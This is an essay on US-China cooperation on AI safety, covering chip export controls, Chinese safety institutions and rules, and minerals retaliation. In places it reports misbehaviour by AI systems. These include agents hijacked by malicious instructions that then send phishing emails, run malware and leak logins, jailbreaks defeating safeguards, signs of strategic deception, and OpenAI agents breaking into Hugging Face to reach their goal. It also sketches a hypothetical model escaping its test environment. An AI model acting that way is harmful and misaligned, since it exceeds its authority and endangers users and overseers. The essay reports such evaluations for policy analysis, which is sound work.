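*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article, starts with a person who uses AI to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid. The danger is the same whether that person lives in China, the United States or India. A criminal can choose among models, and will presumably pick a capable one with weak safeguards. If nine laboratories protect their models well and a tenth does not, the criminal can use the tenth's model, and US law may not reach that laboratory.

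Sullivan also warns of dangers that don't involve criminals. Armed forces that use AI to decide faster could stumble into a war, and AI trading systems could crash a market. Further in the future, a powerful system might pursue aims its makers never intended.

A commentary from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, raises the possibility that a government will mistake an AI malfunction for an attack. The OpenAI incident that alarmed Amodei shows how this might happen. If the agents had broken into a Chinese grid operator, officials in Beijing would have had to work out, perhaps within hours, whether an American company had lost control of its software or the US government had ordered the intrusion.

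The argument from shared danger applies much better to private misuse and loss of control than to state misuse, because a drone swarm that frightens Taiwan is an advantage to the Chinese army. Even when two governments both fear a pandemic, each can accept a slightly higher risk of one in return for a military edge. Shared danger is therefore a reason for them to talk, but we can't infer from it how much either would give up.

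### Why racing could make things worse

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay urging the United States to beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Brakel (2024) replied in *Panda vs. Eagle* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

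Brakel's main point is that a race is worth winning only if the winner can control what it builds. Aschenbrenner himself called controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved problem. If there is a real chance that an American AGI would kill everyone, limits agreed with other countries may serve the United States better than speed.

Brakel also considers what happens if researchers do solve that problem. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. A rival that believed this would have reason to strike before the United States built it, and Brakel thinks China and Russia would probably strike. I give more weight to their fear of nuclear retaliation than he does, but even a small chance of such a war is a serious danger.

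A race also puts pressure on companies to test less, since a company that spends three extra months on testing gives its rivals three months. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came near agreed danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is good evidence that competition makes companies less cautious, and researchers have also studied this trade-off between speed and safety in formal models. But American companies also compete with one another, so a deal with Beijing would remove only part of the pressure.

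Denying China the technology could add to that pressure by leading Beijing to see American AI as a threat to party rule. Brundage and Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that Chinese leaders may then cut corners on safety, bring forward an invasion of Taiwan or merge the country's AI companies into one national champion. They could also build a giant data centre much faster than the United States could. Leaders who felt less threatened would have more room for precautions. They would also have less reason to distrust an American proposal to slow down for safety than if the United States were cutting off their chips.

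This is plausible, but Brundage and Werner offer it mostly as a prediction. They wrote two and a half years after the first chip rule and thought that Beijing did not yet see AI as a matter of the party's survival. They also note that China had been investing in its own chip supply for a decade, since well before the controls. Lifting the controls would remove one of China's motives for racing but leave others.

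### The footrace

The best-known version of the argument about racing came after DeepSeek released R1. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, an essay for the legal website Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts at the beginning, may as well run. If both start level and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

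A simple inequality captures the reasoning. Let p be a country's chance of winning, G what it gains by winning and L what it loses by losing, and count a truce as zero. Racing beats a truce only if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, a country should race only when its chance of winning is above 75 per cent, so it should take the truce if the two sides are evenly matched.

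However, a clear leader might reasonably refuse to cooperate. Goldstein and Salib themselves doubted that China had drawn level, and in April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation still found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models (CAISI, 2026). Nobody knows whether eight months is a large lead, because nobody knows how long the race will last. Effective chip controls would also raise America's chance of winning. A reader who accepts the comparison to a footrace could therefore conclude that Washington should tighten the controls until it is confident of victory.

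Goldstein and Salib anticipate a related objection, that an AI race has no fixed finish and a bigger lead may bring ever bigger rewards, especially if AI speeds up its own improvement. They agree that in such a race a country should push harder the further ahead it is. But when two rivals are level, they argue, each gains little from its next step and can cancel the other's gain by matching its investment. This reply is weaker than it looks, because China would need chips to match American investment, and the export controls exist to keep chips from China.

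Brakel's point about control fills much of this gap. If racing raises the chance of a disaster that would destroy both winner and loser, even a country certain to win has to weigh that risk against the benefits of winning. The case against racing then holds even if the countries are not evenly matched, provided that the danger of losing control is large and a truce would reduce it.

Goldstein and Salib also question what a country would gain from dominance. They expect advanced AI to bring rapid growth, scientific progress and cures for diseases, all of which countries could have without dominating one another. A cancer drug works just as well in Ohio if hospitals in Wuhan also have it. Military security is different because it depends on a country's strength relative to its rivals, and it is the main concern of those who support withholding AI. Goldstein and Salib therefore want to preserve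 the current balance of power.

They propose to do this through a joint laboratory, which they present as a very different approach from restricting China's chips. An American and a Chinese chief executive would run it together, and the two governments would share control and tax revenue equally. Both countries would get the strongest AI at the same moment, so neither would be tempted to use it before the other caught up. The laboratory would have to stay ahead of all others, or each government would suspect the other of racing in secret. The plan would also give the Chinese Communist Party the best AI in the world, which is what withholding is meant to prevent.

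### What China has to fear

Brakel admits that cooperation is pointless if China would race regardless, but China has reasons not to race. An engineered pathogen would spread through Chinese cities as readily as American ones, and the Chinese Communist Party, which is intent on keeping control, has little to gain from AI that nobody can direct.

Brakel found Chinese experts divided in 2024 over restraining AI development. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, had warned that reckless development could threaten humanity. So had Xue Lan, who leads the state's expert committee on AI governance. The head of a state-backed AGI programme and the science minister opposed restraint. Brakel judged that the cautious side was winning for now.

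Since then Chinese institutions have begun to do more of the technical work. In February 2025 several of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the counterpart of the American and British AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). That July the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models for seven kinds of severe risk. Knight and Singer report that the lab found biological and chemical risks in most of the models and signs of strategic deception in several. Chinese officials now also talk about losing control of AI.

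It is less clear how urgent they consider it. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter issue from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank. The report acknowledged that AGI could escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Misuse by criminals and terrorists may be easier to agree on, and another Tsinghua CISS commentary calls it perhaps the most promising area for joint work.

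Knight and Singer offer gene editing as a precedent. In 2018 a Chinese researcher, He Jiankui, revealed the birth of twins whose genes he had secretly altered in the hope of protecting them from HIV. The government at first praised the work, then punished him after scientists around the world objected. It later outlawed unauthorised editing of inheritable genes and set up a national ethics committee, so that its rules, at least on paper, now resemble those in Europe and North America. The case shows that Beijing will sometimes adopt international safety standards without a treaty. However, limits on AI could require China to give up a military advantage, which the gene-editing ban did not.

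### Talks alongside the controls

Knight and Singer want the two countries to compete fiercely while working together on how to look for dangers, without telling each other exactly what they find. For example, both sides could discuss how to organise red teams, groups that attack a model's safeguards to expose weaknesses. They could also discuss how to safely run laboratory studies that measure whether AI helps people with dangerous biology, using harmless experiments as stand-ins. They would keep secret the prompts that got past the safeguards and any hazardous knowledge the work produced.

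Knight and Singer apply the same distinction in their advice on safeguards. Engineers can discuss content filters and limits on what an AI agent can do without revealing how the model works, because these safeguards sit outside it. Knight and Singer would leave out techniques that need access to the model's inner workings, since those could help a rival build a better model.

During the Cold War, American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union about preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, including permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without a code. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that earlier contacts helped make this cooperation work, while a lack of them hindered similar efforts with China and Pakistan. If that is right, talks that achieve little now may still be useful,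 because officials will need the relationships later.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, asks for even less and treats binding agreements as a bonus. Under his "AI safety in parallel," each government reduces the dangers at home because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The two would exchange warnings about emerging threats and methods for testing models, and each would learn how seriously the other takes a given risk. Without such contact, he argues, leaders will assume that the other side has abandoned safety, and they will race harder.

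Sheehan also rules out trading looser chip controls for Chinese promises of more safety. Safety takes sustained effort, and he thinks a government that treats it as a concession won't do the work. In his view, the Americans should leave if Chinese officials want to discuss only chips. Goldstein and Salib would replace chip restrictions with a shared laboratory, so they have little in common with Sheehan beyond the wish to cooperate. Brundage and Werner, whose position is between these two, think the controls have slowed China's progress but won't keep it from eventually having very powerful AI. They want Washington to use the extra time to negotiate.

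Even modest talks are slow. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 without significant results. Knight and Singer blame the makeup of the delegations, since the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent diplomats more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. Sullivan recalls that the two countries took more than a year to negotiate a single statement, made in November 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Singer (2026) nevertheless argued during the Beijing summit in May that 2026 was a much better time for talks than 2024.

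### Safety at Chinese laboratories

According to figures Anthropic cites, 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published safety test results in 2025. For the Future of Life Institute's more detailed index, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-minus, and DeepSeek got an F. All three failed on risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous abilities, and none had published a safety framework, which sets out what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous.

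Companies outside China got poor grades too. Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, and Mistral came last. Anthropic came first with a C-plus. No company scored higher than a D-plus on preparing for existential risk.

A laboratory that publishes nothing may still test its models. Sheehan points out that China requires companies to register and test them, though Knight and Singer add that regulators have historically looked for politically unwelcome answers. This is changing somewhat. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 a think tank under China's industry ministry widened its safety benchmark to cover frontier risks.

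Outsiders can also test Chinese models directly, because companies publish so many of them. The comparison Anthropic uses, 94 per cent against 8, comes from CAISI's September 2025 study of DeepSeek, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises. CAISI got those figures using a common jailbreak, a form of words that gets a model past its safeguards. The Chinese model was R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested.

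CAISI also tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

These results do not show how DeepSeek's own service would respond, because CAISI ran the weights on local machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* reports that CAISI acknowledged methodological limitations in its measurements. The agency also works for a government that is competing with China. But private researchers found much the same weakness in a newer model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026)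 reports that attackers with little skill defeated the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98 to 100 per cent of tests.

Other Chinese models have done better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes mixed results for a model released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, and publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. But it never refused requests to develop working software exploits when the testers stated no malicious purpose. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but many more than American ones. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own.

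A month later, American and British government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, but that it was less capable than the strongest American models. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

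By the autumn there were some signs of improvement. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists a staged release of GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on offensive cyber use of Kimi. The organisation also monitors models from leading developers around the world, and in May it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

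### A reason to withhold or a reason to help

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, read the DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Supporters of withholding can go further and argue that if a developer protects its models badly, the world is safer when those models are weak, and that fewer chips should keep them weaker. Kimi K3 fits this view because its poor safeguards would matter more if it could reliably complete the simulated attack.

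Knight and Singer cite the same two percentages as a reason to work with Beijing. Controls may delay a capable Chinese model, but they don't improve its safeguards, and the delay can be short. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. If China will develop such models anyway, Americans benefit from better testing there.

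These conclusions are compatible. A government could restrict chips to limit what Chinese models can do and also share testing methods to make them safer. Open-weight models are a harder problem for both approaches. Users who can remove a model's own safeguards can also leave out the external filters that Knight and Singer want the two countries to discuss, and withholding does not help with a model that is already public.

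The most useful topic may therefore be which models companies should publish at all. In *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, Casper thinks the two countries' interests in overseeing the most advanced open-weight models are converging. China's commerce ministry has met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. So far, though, Beijing has let companies publish models as strong as Kimi K3.

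### Objections to cooperating

China may take what the United States offers and give nothing back, but this matters less for the modest proposals. If American advice on testing leads a Chinese laboratory to catch a dangerous model before release, Americans are safer even if they learn nothing in return. Sheehan's plan does not rely on trust either, since officials can use detailed questions to judge whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. A partner that cheats in a mutual slowdown or a joint laboratory could gain a great deal, so the case for those proposals depends on whether each side can check the other and whether China keeps its agreements.

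Even honest talks may achieve less than they seem to promise, because the two sides can mean different things by "safety." China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risk but warns that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. An American delegation that asks for better safeguards might unintentionally be asking for better censorship. Talks about specific dangers such as pathogens would reduce this problem.

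A deal might also give China time to catch up. This is a strong objection to a pause that binds only American companies, but it hardly applies to exchanging testing methods, which slows nobody down. Goldstein and Salib would answer that parity is the aim, because two countries with equal AI have less reason to fear a sudden attack. That will not persuade anyone who thinks a Chinese government with equal AI would be a disaster in itself. Brundage and Werner reply more practically that China will get powerful AI eventually, so getting China to handle it carefully matters more than extending the American lead by a few months. Their argument is somewhat weaker if, as Amodei believes, the most dangerous period is short and comes soon, because delaying China by a year or two could then cover much of it.

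The hardest objection to answer is that cooperation may strengthen a dictatorship. RAND points out that many techniques for making AI safer can also make it more useful. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for instance, helps both hospitals and secret police. Sheehan accepts some of this risk and would share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, even with an adversary, though in practice nobody can measure the two effects that precisely. Withholding advanced AI, however, would probably only delay automated repression.

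Brundage and Werner go further and want Washington to reassure Beijing that the United States does not mean to destabilise the party's authority. That might well make Chinese leaders more careful with AI. But for people who fear that AI will make the party's rule permanent, such a promise gives up much of what they hoped to protect, and Chinese citizens would have no say in it.

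## How Beijing sees the two policies

Chinese officials seldom discuss American safety proposals without bringing up the export controls on chips. They suspect that Americans who call for limits on AI mainly want to stay ahead, and the controls make that suspicion easy to defend. Beijing has still agreed to talks, and Chinese scientists and party journals now warn Chinese readers about AI catastrophe.

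A foreign ministry briefing mostly shows what Beijing wants foreigners to hear. Domestic rules and the party's articles for its own members are better evidence of Beijing's priorities, although party journals also print propaganda.

### The September reply to Amodei

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. Two days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Stan reports that the commerce ministry took the essay as further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI".

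It was odd for a ministry to treat a chief executive's personal essay as American policy, but Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, offered a reason. He told Global Times that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as the technology that will decide national security and the future of civilisation. Trump, however, did not want to adopt the safety half of Amodei's plan. On the same Monday, he dismissed calls for his administration to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

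Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, made a stronger objection. He said Amodei accepts that pacing AI will eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and widen the American lead. Xiang's description is fair. Amodei answers that the lead gives American companies time to be careful, but this means China would have to accept a handicap so that its rivals could be careful. KPBS quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, on the question this raises in Beijing: if Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting frontier compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

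Chinese scholars do not expect a change of president to end America's competition with China. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the last three American administrations all saw China as their most important competitor in AI, according to the university's AI governance centre, CGAIG. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen summit the friendliest meeting between Xi and Trump that year but told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that it would not change America's choice to compete.

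Beijing also rejects the charge that Chinese companies steal American models' abilities through distillation. In the week before Amodei's essay, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. The commerce ministry called the claims groundless, pointed out that many AI companies use distillation, and accused Washington of pursuing a monopoly. Companies do routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, but that does not justify taking abilities from a competitor's model, which is what the agencies were complaining about.

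### Global governance on Chinese terms

China's official alternative is a system centred on the United Nations, in which poorer countries would have a larger say. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. A year later Xi told the World AI Conference that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable. Qiushi, the party's leading theory journal, published a commentary on the speech, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026). It lists China's offers to developing countries, including 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

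The same commentary argues that artificial barriers to technology widen the gap between countries and increase risk. On this view, access to AI is part of safety, so chip controls make the world less safe. Washington sees access as a commercial or military concession. The two governments can therefore both endorse "safe AI for all" while disagreeing about whether a Chinese company should be able to buy a Blackwell chip.

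Beijing has an interest in working through the UN because most members are developing countries with few advanced chips, and many of them would welcome cheap open-weight models from China. But Beijing has not used the UN as a reason to refuse bilateral talks. On 28 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, Guo called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for AI governance while repeating that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

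### Liu Chong's minimum framework

A more specific proposal came two days later from Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. Liu wants the two countries to manage the worst risks together even if their rivalry intensifies. The Korean reporter Choi describes the plan in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, drawing on an account in the South China Morning Post.

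Liu would start with shared terms for risk. Officials, companies and researchers in both countries should be able to agree on:

- how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous autonomy;
- which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident;
- when growing risk should lead a developer to slow training or stop it.

Many safety proposals rely on red lines, fixed limits that no developer may cross. Liu thinks AI changes too fast for anyone to draw such lines clearly, so he prefers responses that get stronger as the risk grows. Suppose a model escapes from a test environment but does no damage. Under a graded system the developer's government might only have to notify the other side. If the model then attacked outside computers, the agreed response might be to halt its training. (The example is an illustration, not Liu's own.)

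Under Liu's framework, neither country would have to share its core technology or model parameters, or adopt the other's industrial policy. Liu also separates risk management from the contest over technology, so the framework could begin while the chip controls remain. Sheehan also wants to keep safety talks separate from bargaining over chips.

Graded responses require someone to judge how serious an event is, and a government whose own company caused the event will be tempted to rate it low. Red lines partly avoid this problem. Liu also demands more of the American side. He wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks because many of their best models are closed to outsiders. That argument is reasonable but incomplete, because leading Chinese laboratories have published even less about their safety work.

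Scholars have done some of the groundwork on shared terms. Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue on AI since October 2019, and each has published three reports on terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*. In *超越二元论*, Qi (2025) of Peking University gives a theoretical reason for this work. He classifies relations between countries on AI by how severe a risk is and how easily people can identify it. If two countries judge severity differently, he argues, they will also differ in their willingness to cooperate and in the precautions they take, which causes friction.

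CICIR's link to the security ministry suggests that officials at least tolerate Liu's ideas. But these ideas are still a scholar's proposals, and the government has not publicly gone as far as his suggestion that developers might have to stop training.

### Rules at home

China regulates AI more than the United States does in some respects, but its binding rules mainly cover the content that models generate. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of any public generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and register its algorithms. A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out how to test these services. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

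Such tests give regulators experience and get companies used to testing models before release. But a high score reveals little about whether the model could evade its operators' control or help someone design a pathogen.

Catastrophic risk appears more clearly in voluntary guidance. In September 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In April 2025 Xi had told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, to build systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a general commitment to monitor and assess AI risks.

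None of this amounts to a decision to slow AI development. In July, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and Qiushi explained that stability without speed is stagnation. In the same few days in September, Beijing warned of AI's dangers and rejected American calls for slower development (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

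### What Chinese experts and officials fear

Some of China's best-known AI researchers have gone further than the government. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told People's Daily (2026), the party's main newspaper, that it would be better to slow down a little and lay firm foundations for safety than to rush humanity towards disaster. Developers now teach models human values largely through people's feedback on their answers, and Zeng thinks this will probably fail with superintelligence. He wants an international body with real power to coordinate safety.

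In April 2026, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, founder of Tsinghua's AI industry institute, signed a joint statement with Western scientists in London. They warned that within a year people with limited technical skill could launch some cyberattacks that now only states can carry out, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

Other prominent figures are much less worried. Wang Weiguang, a senior party theorist, concluded in a 2026 article that humanity can create AI and "will surely also be capable of controlling it" (translated in Cowhig 2026, *Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*). Wang argues that AI lacks the social and historical experience behind human thought. That may be true, but a system could cause great harm without thinking as people do.

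The heads of Chinese AI companies have begun to discuss artificial general intelligence openly, and Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, says that the leaders of DeepSeek and Z.ai both stressed safety evaluation when they spoke of it recently. Their ambitions conflict with this emphasis on safety. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*.

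The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has given the most detailed public warning about AI of any official. His essay of 13 September listed six threats, according to World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*. Enemies could use fake videos and automated accounts to spread political rumours. AI could make hacking cheaper and help foreign spies collect secrets. Countries with an advantage could use technology controls to keep it, regulation could fall behind, and AI could transform warfare. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples of the new danger to networks.

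Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that the essay did not mention human extinction. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, read the essay as a sign that Beijing would approach the coming talks as an adversary and would not trade political security for an international safety agreement. Gao may be right, though a minister whose job is to find foreign enemies would probably describe almost any technology this way.

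On 16 November, *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the article did not call for slower development.

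### Sincere concern and tactical use

The best evidence that Beijing is sincere is that these warnings also appear at home. If it raised the subject only to win concessions from foreigners, it would have little reason to alarm its own officials in *Qiushi*. Chinese researchers had also warned about uncontrolled AI for years before the leader-level talks, and they can reach the government through channels such as the expert committee that Xue Lan leads. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* uses Sheehan's phrase "world of ideas" for the scholarly debates that help shape Chinese policy.

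But an alarming story about AI can also portray Americans as reckless. In another post, Cowhig translated a Global Times report, carried by a state-run site in September, that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The report presumably frightened some Chinese readers, and it was also bad publicity for an American company.

One article from July 2026 combines the two motives. *Qiushi*'s website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"; Zhong, 2026) after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Zhong compares the agents to a student who climbs out of an exam to search the teacher's desk for the answers. The article explains how an AI system can do harm without malice, by removing whatever stands between it and its goal, and describes loss of control as a risk that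 more and more people consider real. It then blames American policy for neglecting safety and ends by condemning countries that put their own security above that of others, a common Chinese complaint about the export controls.

The explanation of the danger is accurate and would be useful to an official who knew nothing about it. The political conclusion is convenient for Beijing, but that doesn't make the explanation insincere. American politicians also use real dangers from Chinese AI to argue for policies they already wanted.

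Beijing has not yet shown how much it would give up to reduce catastrophic risk. Guidance, speeches and study groups require little sacrifice. A rule that delayed the release of a strong Chinese model because of what it might do abroad would be much better evidence that the risk is a priority than another article. For now, the leadership seems to take catastrophic risk seriously enough to prepare for it, but not enough to accept slower development.

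### Why Beijing discouraged chip purchases

Chinese officials were unenthusiastic when Washington reopened sales of the H20 and later allowed the H200. Within weeks of the H20 decision, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security flaws in the chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, and later to avoid the H200 unless they had a special need for it.

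One reason is that Beijing wants a domestic chip industry, which needs customers. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an article in a magazine published by *Qiushi*, Yang (2026) admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips and that its own chip software is immature. Developers who stay with Nvidia also stay with Nvidia's software, so they don't help find and fix the faults in Huawei's. Yang argues that outside pressure and huge demand from Chinese industry can together push China to develop its own chips and more efficient methods.

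The other reason is that American permission might not last, so a Chinese company would have reason to hesitate before building its next data centre around American chips. Washington had already reversed itself once over the H20. Lutnick then said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, which gave them little reason to buy it. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that China could buy certain chips but said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead, according to another CGAIG analysis.

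By discouraging purchases of American chips, Beijing leaves Chinese developers with less compute in the short term. The policy also weakens the argument that selling China second-best chips will keep it dependent, because Beijing is aware of that aim. Officials can still consistently object to the rule against renting chips, because rented chips give developers a stopgap while domestic factories catch up.

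### Minerals and the January deadline

Beijing's strongest means of retaliation is its control of raw materials. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Manufacturers use gallium and germanium in semiconductors, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants.

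China began restricting exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024, after the Biden administration expanded its chip controls, Beijing banned exports of both metals, and of antimony, to the United States. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that some American companies ran short and had to bring in supplies through third countries. Like the American chip controls, the ban did damage but was partly evaded.

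Rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars and weapons, gave Beijing more leverage. China put controls on seven of them in April 2025, during the tariff war, and extended the restrictions in October. The controls helped make Washington back down. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of October, and China suspended that month's measures and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The truce now runs to 10 January 2027.

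On 17 November 2026, China's commerce ministry said that the new rule on rented chips violated understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead. Beijing could easily retaliate by letting the suspension of the minerals ban expire as scheduled on 27 November.

On 24 November 2026, China extended its suspension of export controls on strategic metals from 28 November to 27 January 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, called this "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). But the extension lasts only two months, while the previous suspension lasted a year. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, explained in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that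 exporters still need licences and that the ban on sales to American military users remains.

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, had recommended similar restraint on rare earths at the time of the Shenzhen summit, before the ministry announced the extension. She told Bloomberg that Trump was Xi's best option for stopping further controls. In her view, officials in Beijing knew that divisions inside Trump's administration had produced the latest restrictions, so they had reason to protect the relationship with him. Reimposing rare-earth controls would destroy the truce. The short extension ends 17 days after the truce does, so Beijing can see whether Washington renews the truce before deciding what to do about the minerals.

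The threat will probably weaken over time as other countries open mines and refineries, but that takes years. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2025 that no Western project was expected to reach a large scale within 12 months (*China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*).

On 25 November, a day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. China's commerce ministry called for dialogue and reserved the right to take "necessary measures". Xi and Trump are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before the truce expires.

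## Three proposals for joining pressure and talks

American analysts have proposed three main ways to combine the chip controls with talks. The United States could tighten the controls until China is far enough behind to want an agreement. It could run the controls and the talks separately and expect each to help on its own. Or it could offer to ease the controls in return for Chinese commitments on safety.

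### Widening the gap first

Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argued for pressure before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. In Biden's White House, he worked on the chip controls he now defends.

McGuire accepts that neither country wants terrorists to get a model that can help them build a biological weapon. But he thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States. He put the gap, which Beijing believes it can close, at eight months. Beijing would see a limit that stopped it from catching up as arms control, which Chinese military strategists describe as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. McGuire thinks Beijing sees safety talks mainly as a chance to get more American technology.

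McGuire therefore wants Washington to stop licensed sales, smuggling, chip rental and the use of American tools in Chinese chip factories. He expects this to widen the lead to 18 or 24 months. Under his proposal, officials could still talk to Beijing, but only about safety, and they should refuse to discuss export controls. He does not expect such talks to produce an agreement soon, but thinks they could build relationships for later negotiations.

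If the gap were wide and growing, he argues, Beijing would see American AI as a grave threat and would want a deal that put even modest limits on it. China would have little bargaining power. It would probably comply with the deal, fearing that superior American models could detect cheating and help the United States retaliate. Washington would therefore eventually offer some restraint in its own AI development rather than chips.

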